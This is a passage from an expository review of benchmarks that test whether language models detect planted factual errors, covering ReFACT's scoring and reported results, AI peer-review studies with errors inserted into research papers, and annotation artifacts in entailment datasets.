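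Errors can also be identified without marking where they start and end. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, had models describe in words each way in which a summary departs from its source document. Another model then checked whether these descriptions matched the ones people had written. This avoided having to decide whether the error in "record number of sales" was the whole phrase or just "record". The best of the four large models they tested reached an F1 score of 0.67. The score depends on a model's judgment, though, so they had to check that judgment against people's.

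### When does a correction count?

Wang and colleagues count a correction as right only if it matches the original phrase exactly, apart from spacing. "DNA" would fail because the original says "your DNA", and "osmotic balance" would fail in the item about the frog because the original says "osmotic equilibrium". The correction scores therefore probably understate how often the models corrected the errors.

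An alternative is to measure similarity in meaning, commonly with BERTScore. It represents each word-piece as a list of numbers that reflects its context, pairs each word-piece in one text with the most similar one in the other, and averages the similarities. But DNA and RNA appear in very similar contexts, so a model that left the error "your RNA" unchanged would still score highly. Wang and colleagues found that several models had BERTScores above 0.85 even though they rarely restored the right phrase, and they left the measure out of their main results.

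Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues note in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* that similarity measures in general often fail to distinguish fluent false text from true text. These measures are especially unsuitable here because they reward resemblance, and a planted error is meant to resemble the truth.

### The scores

The average in the last column gives the five scores equal weight.

| Model | Judging one answer | Comparing two | Locating negations | Locating swaps | Correcting swaps | Average |
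|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
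| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

GPT-4o's average of 0.54 is well above what guessing would produce. Guessing at random in both judgment tasks and scoring zero on the other three would give an average of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.20. The two small Llama models scored only slightly higher than that. Llama 3.2 1B located none of the negations, which is worse than picking sentences at random, so it may often have failed to return a sentence in the required form.

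Gemma 3 27B did best on single answers. Its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, wrote the errors, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find its own errors easier to detect. It is unclear whether this extends to a newer model of the same family. GPT-4o's lead in correction, 0.28 against 0.24, could easily be due to chance, because with 474 swaps each score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Any mislabelled items would also lower the scores.

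The correction scores in the paper's text don't match its table. In the March 2026 version, the text gives Gemma 3 27B a score of 0.44 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.23, but names GPT-4o as the best model with 0.28. The table is more likely to be right, because its averages are consistent with its individual scores. With 0.44 for correction, Gemma 3 27B would average 0.56 instead of 0.52, which is higher than GPT-4o's average. The numbers in the text may be left over from an earlier run.

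Only five of the nine models located negations much better than swaps, including GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.47), although Wang and colleagues also write that all of them did. The other four did slightly better on swaps. The scores aren't directly comparable, because finding the right sentence out of six or seven, as the negation task requires, is easier than finding the exact phrase that was swapped. A fairer comparison would count a swap as located if the model marked anything in the right sentence.

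Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.13 on swaps may be misleading. Its average IoU was 0.24, almost the same as Gemma 3 4B's 0.25, but Gemma 3 4B passed the threshold three times as often. Llama may often have listed too many phrases. If a model correctly marks "your RNA" but also marks three other phrases of the same length, its IoU is only 8/32 = 0.25. Most of Gemma 3 27B's lead over the much larger Llama model comes from this one score. Without it, Gemma 3 27B would average 0.53 and Llama 0.51, so the lead is limited evidence for Wang and colleagues' suggestion that data quality or architecture may matter more than size.

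### Two models with the same accuracy

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both judged 67% of single answers correctly, but they made different mistakes. Wang and colleagues report each model's recall, the share of altered answers that it called false, and its precision, the share of the answers it called false that really were altered. Since there are equal numbers of true and altered answers, one can work out how often each model wrongly rejected a true one. If h is the recall, P the precision and f the share of true answers rejected, then

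P = h / (h + f), so f = h(1 − P) / P.

| Model | Altered answers called false | True answers called false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41% | 18% |

Llama caught nearly all the planted errors, but it rejected more than half of the true answers. GPT-4o mini accepted most of the true answers and most of the false ones.

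The F1 score, which Wang and colleagues often cite, combines precision (P) and recall (h) as 2Ph/(P + h). It favors models that often call answers false. Llama has an F1 of 0.73 and GPT-4o 0.67, although they are equally accurate. A program that called every answer false would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.67, the same as GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues justify using F1 by citing unequal numbers of true and false answers, but the numbers are equal in this task.

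### Is it harder to compare two answers than to judge one?

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 on single answers to 0.53 on pairs, and they call this result paradoxical. It would be, because any model that can judge single answers has an easy way to compare two. It can judge each one separately and pick the one it accepts, tossing a coin if it accepts or rejects both. Its chance of being right is then

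P(rejects only the altered answer) + ½ P(gives both the same verdict) = ½(1 + h − f).

This equals the model's accuracy on single answers. A model that scores lower on pairs is making poor use of its ability to judge single answers.

Six of the nine models did have lower accuracy on pairs, including GPT-4o, which fell from 0.67 to 0.60. But Gemma 3 12B rose from 0.65 to 0.71, while its F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.48. (On GitHub, Wang and colleagues give the range for pairs as 48–60%, which leaves this result out.)

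Each pair has one altered answer, and a model that picks one answer as correct is also calling the other one altered, so precision, recall and F1 should all equal accuracy. But F1 is lower than accuracy for every model in the published table, so Wang and colleagues must have calculated it in some other way. They don't explain how, but the numbers fit treating the letters A and B as two classes, calculating F1 for each, and averaging the two scores.

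Something else seems to have gone wrong for Gemma 3 12B and the four smallest models, whose recall on pairs is about two-thirds of their accuracy (0.48 against 0.71, for example). This would happen if a model gave even one reply that was neither A nor B, because standard software would count such replies as a third class, give that class a score of zero, and divide the total by three instead of two. Multiplying by 3/2 to undo this gives Gemma 3 12B an F1 of 0.72, so comparing seems to have been easier than judging for this model.

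GPT-4o seems to have had a different problem, a preference for one letter. Its precision of 0.73, recall of 0.59 and F1 of 0.53 fit a model that chose the same letter in nearly nine out of ten pairs. It would have been right about 98% of the time when that letter was correct and about 22% of the time when it wasn't. By the same reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B chose one letter in about 93% of pairs, which would explain why its accuracy was exactly at chance.

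If this is right, the models' main difficulty was a preference for one position. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that models struggle to tell which of two plausible answers is false. Showing each pair in both orders would test which explanation is right. At the rates estimated above, and if the two replies were independent, GPT-4o would pick the same answer both times in only about 23% of pairs, but would be right in about 93% of those.

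### Do larger models make the same mistakes?

Wang and colleagues also categorized 5,826 wrong guesses that the Gemma and Llama models made when locating errors. The categories included guesses that were close to the error, partly overlapped it, or were unrelated to it. About 61% of the guesses were unrelated to the error, and 91% shared no characters with the correct span. So the strict rule about boundaries explains only a small part of the failures.

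From this they conclude that models fixate on "salient distractors", prominent terms that have nothing to do with the error, and that making models larger doesn't cure it. Their evidence on size is that the unrelated share fell only from 67% in the smallest models to 61% in the largest. But the 67% is for Gemma 3 1B and the 61% is for Llama 3.3 70B. Within each family, the picture is different:

| Family | Unrelated share of wrong guesses, by model size |
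|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 67.3% (1B), 59.0% (4B), 59.2% (12B), 51.8% (27B) |
| Llama 3 | 64.4% (1B), 63.2% (3B), 60.9% (70B) |

The share fell by more than 15 points in the Gemma family, though by less than 4 in the Llama family.

Size can help even if the share of wrong guesses that are unrelated stays constant. If a small model makes 90 wrong guesses, 60 of them unrelated, and a larger one makes 30, 20 of them unrelated, the share is two-thirds for both, but the larger model makes far fewer wrong guesses. The smallest version of Gemma 3 located 13% of negations and 10% of swaps, while the largest located 61% and 46%.

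The evidence for fixation on prominent terms is also weak. Technical terms made up 12.5% of all wrong guesses and named entities 8.8%, while general content made up the largest share, 35.1%. Scientific answers contain many technical terms, so random guesses would land on some of them too. The 12.5% would show a preference for technical terms only if it were higher than the rate expected from random guessing.

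The chart's caption describes models that wrongly highlight "RNA" just because it is a biological term. But in the item about immortality, "RNA" is the planted error. A model that marked it would have found the error, and would fail only for leaving out "your".

Numbers and dates accounted for 7% of Gemma 3 1B's wrong guesses but 17% of Gemma 3 27B's, which is harder to explain than the other changes with size. The larger model may have learned that numbers are often wrong in other texts, though a key-phrase swap usually changes a term.

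### Did worked examples or reasoning help?

Wang and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the prompt for judging single answers, with and without written reasoning. Neither version helped much. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 0.71 to 0.70 with examples alone and to 0.64 with examples and reasoning. The only improvements, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, were smaller than 0.01.

The table with these results labels the scores as F1, but they don't match the F1 scores in the main results. For example, Llama 3.3 70B has 0.65 in this table and 0.73 in the main results. For all seven models in the table, the scores are within about 0.002 of the average of two F1 scores, one for altered answers and one for true answers. This average is a better measure than the F1 for altered answers alone, because a model can't do well on it by rejecting every answer. It is also close to accuracy when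 the classes are the same size.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can't make up for a lack of knowledge by reasoning. But even the basic prompt tells the model to analyze the answer "step by step" before giving a verdict, so the experiment compares different ways of asking for reasoning and has no condition without such a request. It also didn't include any models trained to reason at length before answering.

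Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that reasoning did help models locate errors in summaries. Their models could reason by comparing the summary with its source document, while ReFACT's models had only their memory. A model that has never learned the word "driplines" can't work out by reasoning that physicists use it, but reasoning should help with a geometrical error like swapping the poles and the equator. The results for ReFACT don't separate these kinds of swap.

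Peisakhovsky and colleagues also found that models usually did worse when they had to decide whether a summary contained any error before locating it. The models were too cautious about reporting errors in the first step and missed many. ReFACT avoids this by telling the model that the text contains an error, which makes its localization task easier than checking an ordinary text.

### Checking whether a model agrees with itself

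The September 2025 version of the paper includes a test of SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that looks for signs of uncertainty in a model's output. The model answers the same question several times, and the method checks whether the new answers agree with the text being tested. Facts the model has learned should recur across answers, while invented details should vary.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to single answers, using Gemma 3 27B. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.54, meaning the method rated a randomly chosen altered answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one 54% of the time. With its standard threshold, it flagged 91% of the altered answers, but its precision of 0.51 implies that it also flagged about 87% of the true ones. Gemma did much better when simply asked whether an answer was true.

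SelfCheckGPT did far better in its original setting, for which *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) cites an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.93, compared with 0.54 on ReFACT. These areas also depend on what share of the texts is false. The difference may arise because SelfCheckGPT was designed to check a model's own writing, whereas people wrote ReFACT's answers. If Gemma explains several times why immortality might be possible, it may never mention copying mistakes in DNA, so both the true answer and the altered one will look unsupported. This would explain why the method flagged nearly everything.

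Agreement can also mislead when it occurs. Belikova and Rykov point out that consistency is only an indirect sign that a claim has factual support. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently.

### Can models judge other models' answers?

Wang and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on using models such as GPT-4o to grade other models' answers. GPT-4o judged only 60% of pairs correctly, which they call barely above random. With 1,001 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so GPT-4o was clearly better than chance. But it was still a poor judge, since it got 40% of pairs wrong and, on single answers, missed a third of the errors and rejected a third of the true answers.

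It is less clear how far this applies to other uses of model judges. A judge often has a reference answer to compare with, whereas ReFACT's models had to rely on memory. The two answers in a ReFACT pair also differ in only one sentence or phrase, so a model's preference for whichever answer comes first or second can easily decide which one it picks.

Gharsallah and colleagues used planted errors to test judges. For each of 100 questions, a model paraphrased a correct answer and then wrote four increasingly false versions of it, making 500 answers in total. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence first changes from July 4 to August 5, 1776. In the last version, the year is 1781 and the colonies have escaped Spanish rule instead of British. The researchers then checked whether the judges' scores fell as the number of errors rose.

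The judges mostly put the answers in the right order. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on ReFACT's pairs, but here its scores had a rank correlation of −0.86 with the level of error, where −1 would be perfect. A method that splits an answer into separate claims and compares each with the correct answer tracked the errors better than the judges did. In a later version of the study, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), the judges were generally weaker than the other methods even with a reference answer.

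Newer judges can do well on some tasks. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, where he could easily recognize false statements, then tested whether models could find those errors. The best judges reached an F1 of 0.93. But an invented job or degree in a biography is a different kind of error from "your RNA", which Gemma chose as a change few readers would question.

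## How well do models find errors planted in whole research papers?

ReFACT's altered answers are six or seven sentences long, and when a model has to locate the error, the prompt says that there is one. A research paper has hundreds of sentences, and a model that reviews it typically lists everything that looks wrong. A longer list is more likely to include the planted error, so a model's score depends partly on how many problems it lists.

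A longer text also gives the model more evidence. Finding ReFACT's errors takes knowledge of the subject, but an error in a whole paper can often be found because it contradicts another passage. If someone changes a sample of 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in one section, a reader who knows no astronomy can see that the abstract still gives the old number. A claim about a cited paper is harder to check, because the evidence is in another document.

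Papers also contain real mistakes, and a model that reports one of these instead of the planted error gets no credit. *FLAWS* limits this problem by using only papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference. Peer reviewers should have caught the worst mistakes in these papers, though reviewers miss errors too.

### Four types of error at three severities

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 30 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review), 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. All appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the originals.

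Each of the 30 papers has 12 errors, spread over three altered copies. Each copy has four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one "general issue", such as a typo or a contradiction. Each type appears once at each of three severity levels across the copies. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total is 30 × 12 − 3 = 357.

These examples are from the astrophysics papers:

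| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A figure quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | "As observed in" gas clouds becomes "as predicted by hydrodynamic simulations of" them | An upper bound on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower bound |
| Number | The abstract gives a ratio as 0.35 instead of 0.34 | A "200 times" speedup cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes instead of 4 | 40% of models are inadmissible and "the remaining 75%" are acceptable |
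| Mathematics | A coefficient changes from 2 to 4 | A sum becomes a product | γ² = 1/(1 − v²) becomes γ² = 1/√(1 − v²) |
| General issue | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The "expanding phase" becomes the "contracting phase" | The abstract says that a method's cost grows steeply, but the paper says that it grows only mildly |

Models made the edits, and a program checked mainly that each edit changed the right text and left a usable file. Neither step established that the new text was wrong. For example, one "subtle" citation error deletes "Schechter-like" from a sentence about a model introduced in another paper, which makes the sentence vaguer but leaves it true.

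Zubeldia and colleagues tested 12 reviewing systems. They took the majority verdict of three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on whether a review mentioned a planted error. If the judges were split or unsure, one of them decided again with the whole paper attached. One of the researchers checked 132 decisions about a single paper without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges had counted an error as found when the researcher thought the review had missed it, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

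Skepthical, the researchers' own system, did best in astrophysics, catching 70.6% of the errors. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best in machine learning, with 81.1%. The three strongest systems overall were these two and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which each caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained to write reviews caught less than 3% of all errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

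Without those two models, the average detection rates were:

| Type and field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations, machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers, astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers, machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics, astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics, machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
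| General issues, astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General issues, machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

For general issues, severity doesn't reliably predict how hard an error is to find. The systems caught more of the subtle ones than the clear ones, because a typo is visible within one sentence, while finding a conflict between the methods and the results requires comparing two sections. Severity labels also can't be compared across error types, since the systems caught subtle errors in numbers more often than blatant errors in citations.

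In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) graded severity by how much an error matters to the paper. They had a model map how each paper's claims and evidence support one another, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim in that map. Their own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, and detection generally fell with distance. Researchers often repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, which may make contradictions in them easier to find.

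### Longer instructions and access to sources

Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same models three different prompts. The shortest is a one-sentence request for a referee report, an expert's assessment of a paper for a journal. A 471-word version contains instructions to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, with a brief example of each. The longest, at 5,946 words, explains in detail how to check them.

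| System | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 63.9 | 68.9 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 52.5 / 65.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 11.1 | 20.9 / 48.9 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 / 34.4 | 53.1 / 66.7 | 61.0 / 73.3 |

(Each cell gives the percentage of errors caught in astrophysics, then in machine learning.)

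Much of the improvement comes from telling the model to look for the same kinds of error that the researchers planted. A model that scores low with the one-sentence prompt may therefore still be able to recognize the errors. It may have written about the paper's importance or clarity instead, as many human referees would.

The prompt also affects how the systems compare. In astrophysics, Skepthical was 9 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.5 had the longest prompt, but less than 2 points ahead when GPT-5.5 had the 471-word prompt. The smaller lead could be due to chance.

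Claude Code uses the model in the Claude Opus row, but it can run programs and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it ran no programs on the astrophysics papers and caught fewer errors than the model alone. With the longest prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line programs to check calculations and caught 91% of the errors in numbers, more than any other system in that field. It never downloaded a cited paper, even with the longest prompt.

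Skepthical's procedure requires it to download cited papers and check selected claims against them. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system in the main comparison caught more than 27%. In machine learning papers, it caught 53% and Claude Code caught 60%. Skepthical missed about half of these errors, often because it hadn't selected the altered claim for checking.

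### False alarms on unaltered papers

The 12 systems also reviewed the original papers. GPT-4.1 picked out the definite criticisms in each review and ignored tentative ones and matters of opinion. Each definite criticism was then checked further and classified as a real issue, a false alarm or ambiguous. The false-alarm rate is the share of definite criticisms classified as false alarms.

Apart from the two small models, every system in the main comparison had a false-alarm rate below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of the other nine stayed below 10%, while the three single models with the longest prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. The 471-word prompt had higher detection rates, but it also produced many more false alarms in astrophysics, between 17% and 27% for single models.

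Even a low rate of false criticisms can leave many papers with at least one. If a system makes seven criticisms of each paper, and each has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false criticism per paper is 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%, assuming the errors are independent. The rate can also rise while the number of false criticisms falls. In machine learning, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 criticisms were false with the shortest prompt (9%), compared with 9 of 69 with the longest (13%).

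Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Presumably many of the others pointed out real flaws, so a paper can have many flaws besides the planted errors.

These rates are less certain than the detection rates, because the unaltered papers have no answer key. The correlation between any two judges was at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review mentioned a planted error, but between 0.32 and 0.58 when they decided whether a general criticism of an unaltered paper was justified.

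Mathematical criticisms were the least reliable, with 30% failing the checks in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But Zubeldia and colleagues checked these criticisms with Skepthical's own mathematics module. This may favor Skepthical, because its reviews had already been through the same kind of check.

### Errors made by deleting text

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The first set was too easy to distinguish between models, so Litvak made harder errors, partly by deleting text. One deletion removed a statistical transformation needed to combine results from several studies. Another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

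GPT-5.5 caught the most errors in the revised set, 71 of 100, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so they often missed different errors. The seven that they all missed were omissions.

In one of these seven, Litvak deleted the information about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and a statement that the researchers had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. A careful reviewer should ask about the missing information, because researchers who report only some of their measures can make a chance result look convincing. But the deletion doesn't make any remaining sentence false, and the altered paper looks just like one whose researchers never made such a statement. Missing the omission is a weakness in a reviewer, but it is little evidence of whether a model notices false statements.

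Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models received both an original document and a shortened version. They still did badly at identifying what was missing.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems with the best scores made many comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. The 11 systems in the published ranking made 3,641 comments together. Getting the benefit of pooling them would mean reading about 364 comments per paper, though many are probably duplicates.

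### Checking the errors before planting them

Nguyen and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers, with a procedure that includes a test of whether each edit is really an error:

1. **Extract.** A program finds equations, theorems, proofs and suitable paragraphs, and lists the kinds of error that each could contain.
2. **Generate.** Gemini 3 Flash chooses among these places, writes the altered text, and explains how a careful reader could tell that it is wrong.
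3. **Validate.** A program rejects edits that change nothing, overlap another edit or damage the file.
4. **Verify.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks for evidence against the altered text, usually elsewhere in the paper, and rejects edits that look like typos or contradict nothing.
5. **Inject.** A program puts the remaining errors into the paper, starting from the end so that earlier positions don't shift.

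One of the researchers then checked 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. One faulty edit replaced only the multiplication sign in "5 × 10⁻⁶", which produced the meaningless "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Others added claims that the paper neither supported nor clearly contradicted.

With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the planted errors in a subset of 24 papers. It caught 71.6% when run in OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Most of the improvement was on errors of argument or experimental design. OpenAIReview caught 85% of the experimental errors but only 47% of small changes to equations, hardly more than the single prompt did. Six models running in OpenAIReview caught 83.3% of the errors between them.

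Nguyen and colleagues couldn't measure how many of the comments were wrong, but they have some evidence from a public version of OpenAIReview. Users disliked 283 comments, and a judge model classified 109 of these as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these figures don't give an overall false-alarm rate.

### Keeping only the hard errors

The errors in *FLAWS* are harder by design. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each identified the main claims of 623 papers and wrote errors to undermine them. Each model then discarded the errors it considered too easy, searched the altered papers for the rest, and discarded any it found. This left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. The final test has 713 altered papers with one planted error each.

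The models could return up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, but its first choice was right only 9.0% of the time. Its score rose to 19.2% with three choices and 39.1% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.7% with three choices but only 19.8% with ten, partly because it usually returned just four passages.

Keeping only the errors that a model misses tends to increase the share of invalid ones, as it would in ReFACT. But people judged 110 of a sample of 118 errors to be valid, so invalid errors can explain only a small part of the low scores.

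### Choosing between two research plans

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had models reconstruct the plan of an experiment from a published machine learning paper, then make a small edit that spoils the method, for example by letting the system that the experiment evaluates learn from the test data. The typical plan is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of it. As in ReFACT's comparative task, the tested model sees both versions and picks the sounder one.

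They showed each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and counted an item as correct only if the model picked the original both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Models that were right in only one order usually succeeded when the original came first. This supports the suspicion that a preference for one position, as well as a lack of knowledge, lowered the scores on ReFACT's pairs.

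Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each plan separately from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original scored higher. All the models did worse this way than in single comparisons, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 got 68.8% right. Most models in ReFACT did worse on pairs than on single answers, but that doesn't seem to be a general rule.

The models often noticed the flaw but didn't give it enough weight. Some preferred the altered plan because it was more specific or followed common practice. Models were more accurate when told that one plan contained a flaw, so some of their mistakes came from poor judgment rather than a lack of knowledge.

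People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 items, and the researchers estimate from these reviews that 86% of the whole set is valid. Of the reviewed items that all three of the strongest models at the time missed, 66% were valid, compared with 93% of those that all three got right. The reviewers often agreed that an edit changed the method but considered the new version a reasonable alternative. A perfect model that guessed on the invalid 14%, with a one-in-four chance of being right, would score about 90% (0.86 + 0.14 × 0.25), so Opus 5's score may be closer to the maximum than it appears.

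### Why the rates can't be ranked

Three of the best results are almost the same, at 70.6% in astrophysics for Zubeldia and colleagues, 71% for Litvak and 71.6% for Nguyen and colleagues, but they measure different things.

| Study | Planted errors | What counts as success | Best result | Human check of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 | The judges find the error mentioned in the review | 70.6% and 81.1% | None reported |
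| Litvak | 100 | A judge model matches a comment to the error | 71% | Spot checks |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3,365 | A comment quotes the passage and explains the error | 71.6% | 33 of 40 valid |
| *FLAWS* | 713 | One of up to ten passages matches the error | 39.1% | 110 of 118 valid |
| Ebadian and colleagues | 1,858 | The model picks the original in both orders | 77.9% | About 86% valid |

GPT-5.5 was tested in the first three studies, and its results varied widely with the test. It caught 91% of the mathematical errors in the machine learning papers Zubeldia and colleagues used, but in OpenAIReview a system that included it caught only 47% of Nguyen and colleagues' changes to equations. The two studies used different edits, and Nguyen and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) report that their system's reviews identified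 27% of planted logical errors, against 21% for the next best. Their system uses a much smaller model, so the low rate is weak evidence of how hard the errors are.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the systems face the same errors and the same scoring rule. Small differences still mean little, because with 100 errors the margin of error on Litvak's 71% is about 9 percentage points.

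### What the newer tests add to ReFACT

The strongest models in these studies are much newer than the nine that Wang and colleagues tested, and they can find many planted errors without being told where to look. They may not do equally well on ReFACT, because a model can often find a wrong number or equation in a paper by checking it against the rest of the text, whereas the error "your RNA" doesn't conflict with anything else in the answer about immortality.

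The citation errors are a closer match, because the evidence against them is usually outside the paper. A model that doesn't download the source has to rely on memory, as ReFACT's models did. With the longest prompt, the three single models caught 47.4% of the citation errors in machine learning papers and 16.7% in astrophysics papers.

Part of the gap arose because more of the machine learning errors were easy for someone who knows the field to spot, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude classify the errors, and it put 14 of the 45 machine learning errors in this group, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. If the machine learning errors had had the same mix as the astrophysics errors, the models would still have caught 39.6% of them. The models therefore seem to have learned the machine learning literature better, and in a less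 familiar field, even recent models miss most errors of this kind unless they read the source.

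## Does a high score mean that a model would catch real errors?

A new model that judged 95% of ReFACT's answers correctly might still miss errors in science articles, for two reasons. It might recognize altered answers by cues unrelated to the facts, such as a higher number of negations. Even if its judgments are based on the facts, the errors in the articles may be unlike the ones that Gemma inserted.

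### Words that give an error away

The first problem has a well-known precedent in the datasets for training and testing entailment classifiers. To build one of these, SNLI, crowdworkers wrote three sentences for each photo caption: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Nobody should be able to tell which is which without seeing the caption.

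In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program on the new sentences alone. It labelled 67% of the test sentences correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. To contradict a caption, the workers had often used words like "nobody" and "no", or written that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. These clues probably also inflated the scores of classifiers that read the captions too. The best of three scored 86.5% overall but only 72.7% on the sentences that the simple program got wrong.

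ReFACT could have the same weakness, since 527 of its 1,001 errors are negations. Suppose that 80% of the negated answers contain a word such as "not" or "no", but only 40% of the originals do. A program that rejects every answer with such a word would then judge 70% of these answers correctly. On the key-phrase swaps it would do no better than guessing, so its overall accuracy would be

(527 × 0.70 + 474 × 0.50) / 1,001 ≈ 61%.

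That isn't far below GPT-4o's 67%, even though the program has no scientific knowledge. These percentages are made up, but anyone with the collection could calculate the real ones.

However, Gururangan and colleagues' program learned its clues from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues didn't train their models on ReFACT, so the models couldn't learn clues specific to it. A clue helps such a model only if the model already treats it as a sign of error, as the models in NegHalu seemed to treat "not". Clues are a much greater danger with a detector trained on planted errors.

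To check for such clues, the makers of a test can train a word-counting program on part of the collection and run it on the rest, where it should be right about half the time if there are no clues. The program must be too simple to contain any scientific knowledge, because a biologist can properly reject an altered ReFACT sentence on its own. This differs from SNLI, where knowledge should not reveal the label without the caption.

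If the program does better than chance, deleting the items it gets right can create a new clue, as Gururangan and colleagues warn. For example, once all the contradictions containing "no" are gone, "no" becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. They suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead. For ReFACT, this would mean adding decoys, such as a true answer about coffee with the new sentence "Adenosine does not make you more alert."

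### The habits of the model that writes the errors

Using a language model instead of crowdworkers can make the clues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. They then trained classifiers on the new sentences without the captions, and tested each classifier on sentences from every source:

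| Source of the training sentences | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

GPT-4's sentences were the easiest to classify. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set.

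In the table, the classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences dropped from 96% on GPT-4's writing to between 65% and 73% on the other writers' sentences, so it relied partly on patterns specific to GPT-4. But guessing would score only about 33%, so many of the clues were common to all the writers. A detector can therefore pass a test with a second generator by relying on clues that both generators leave.

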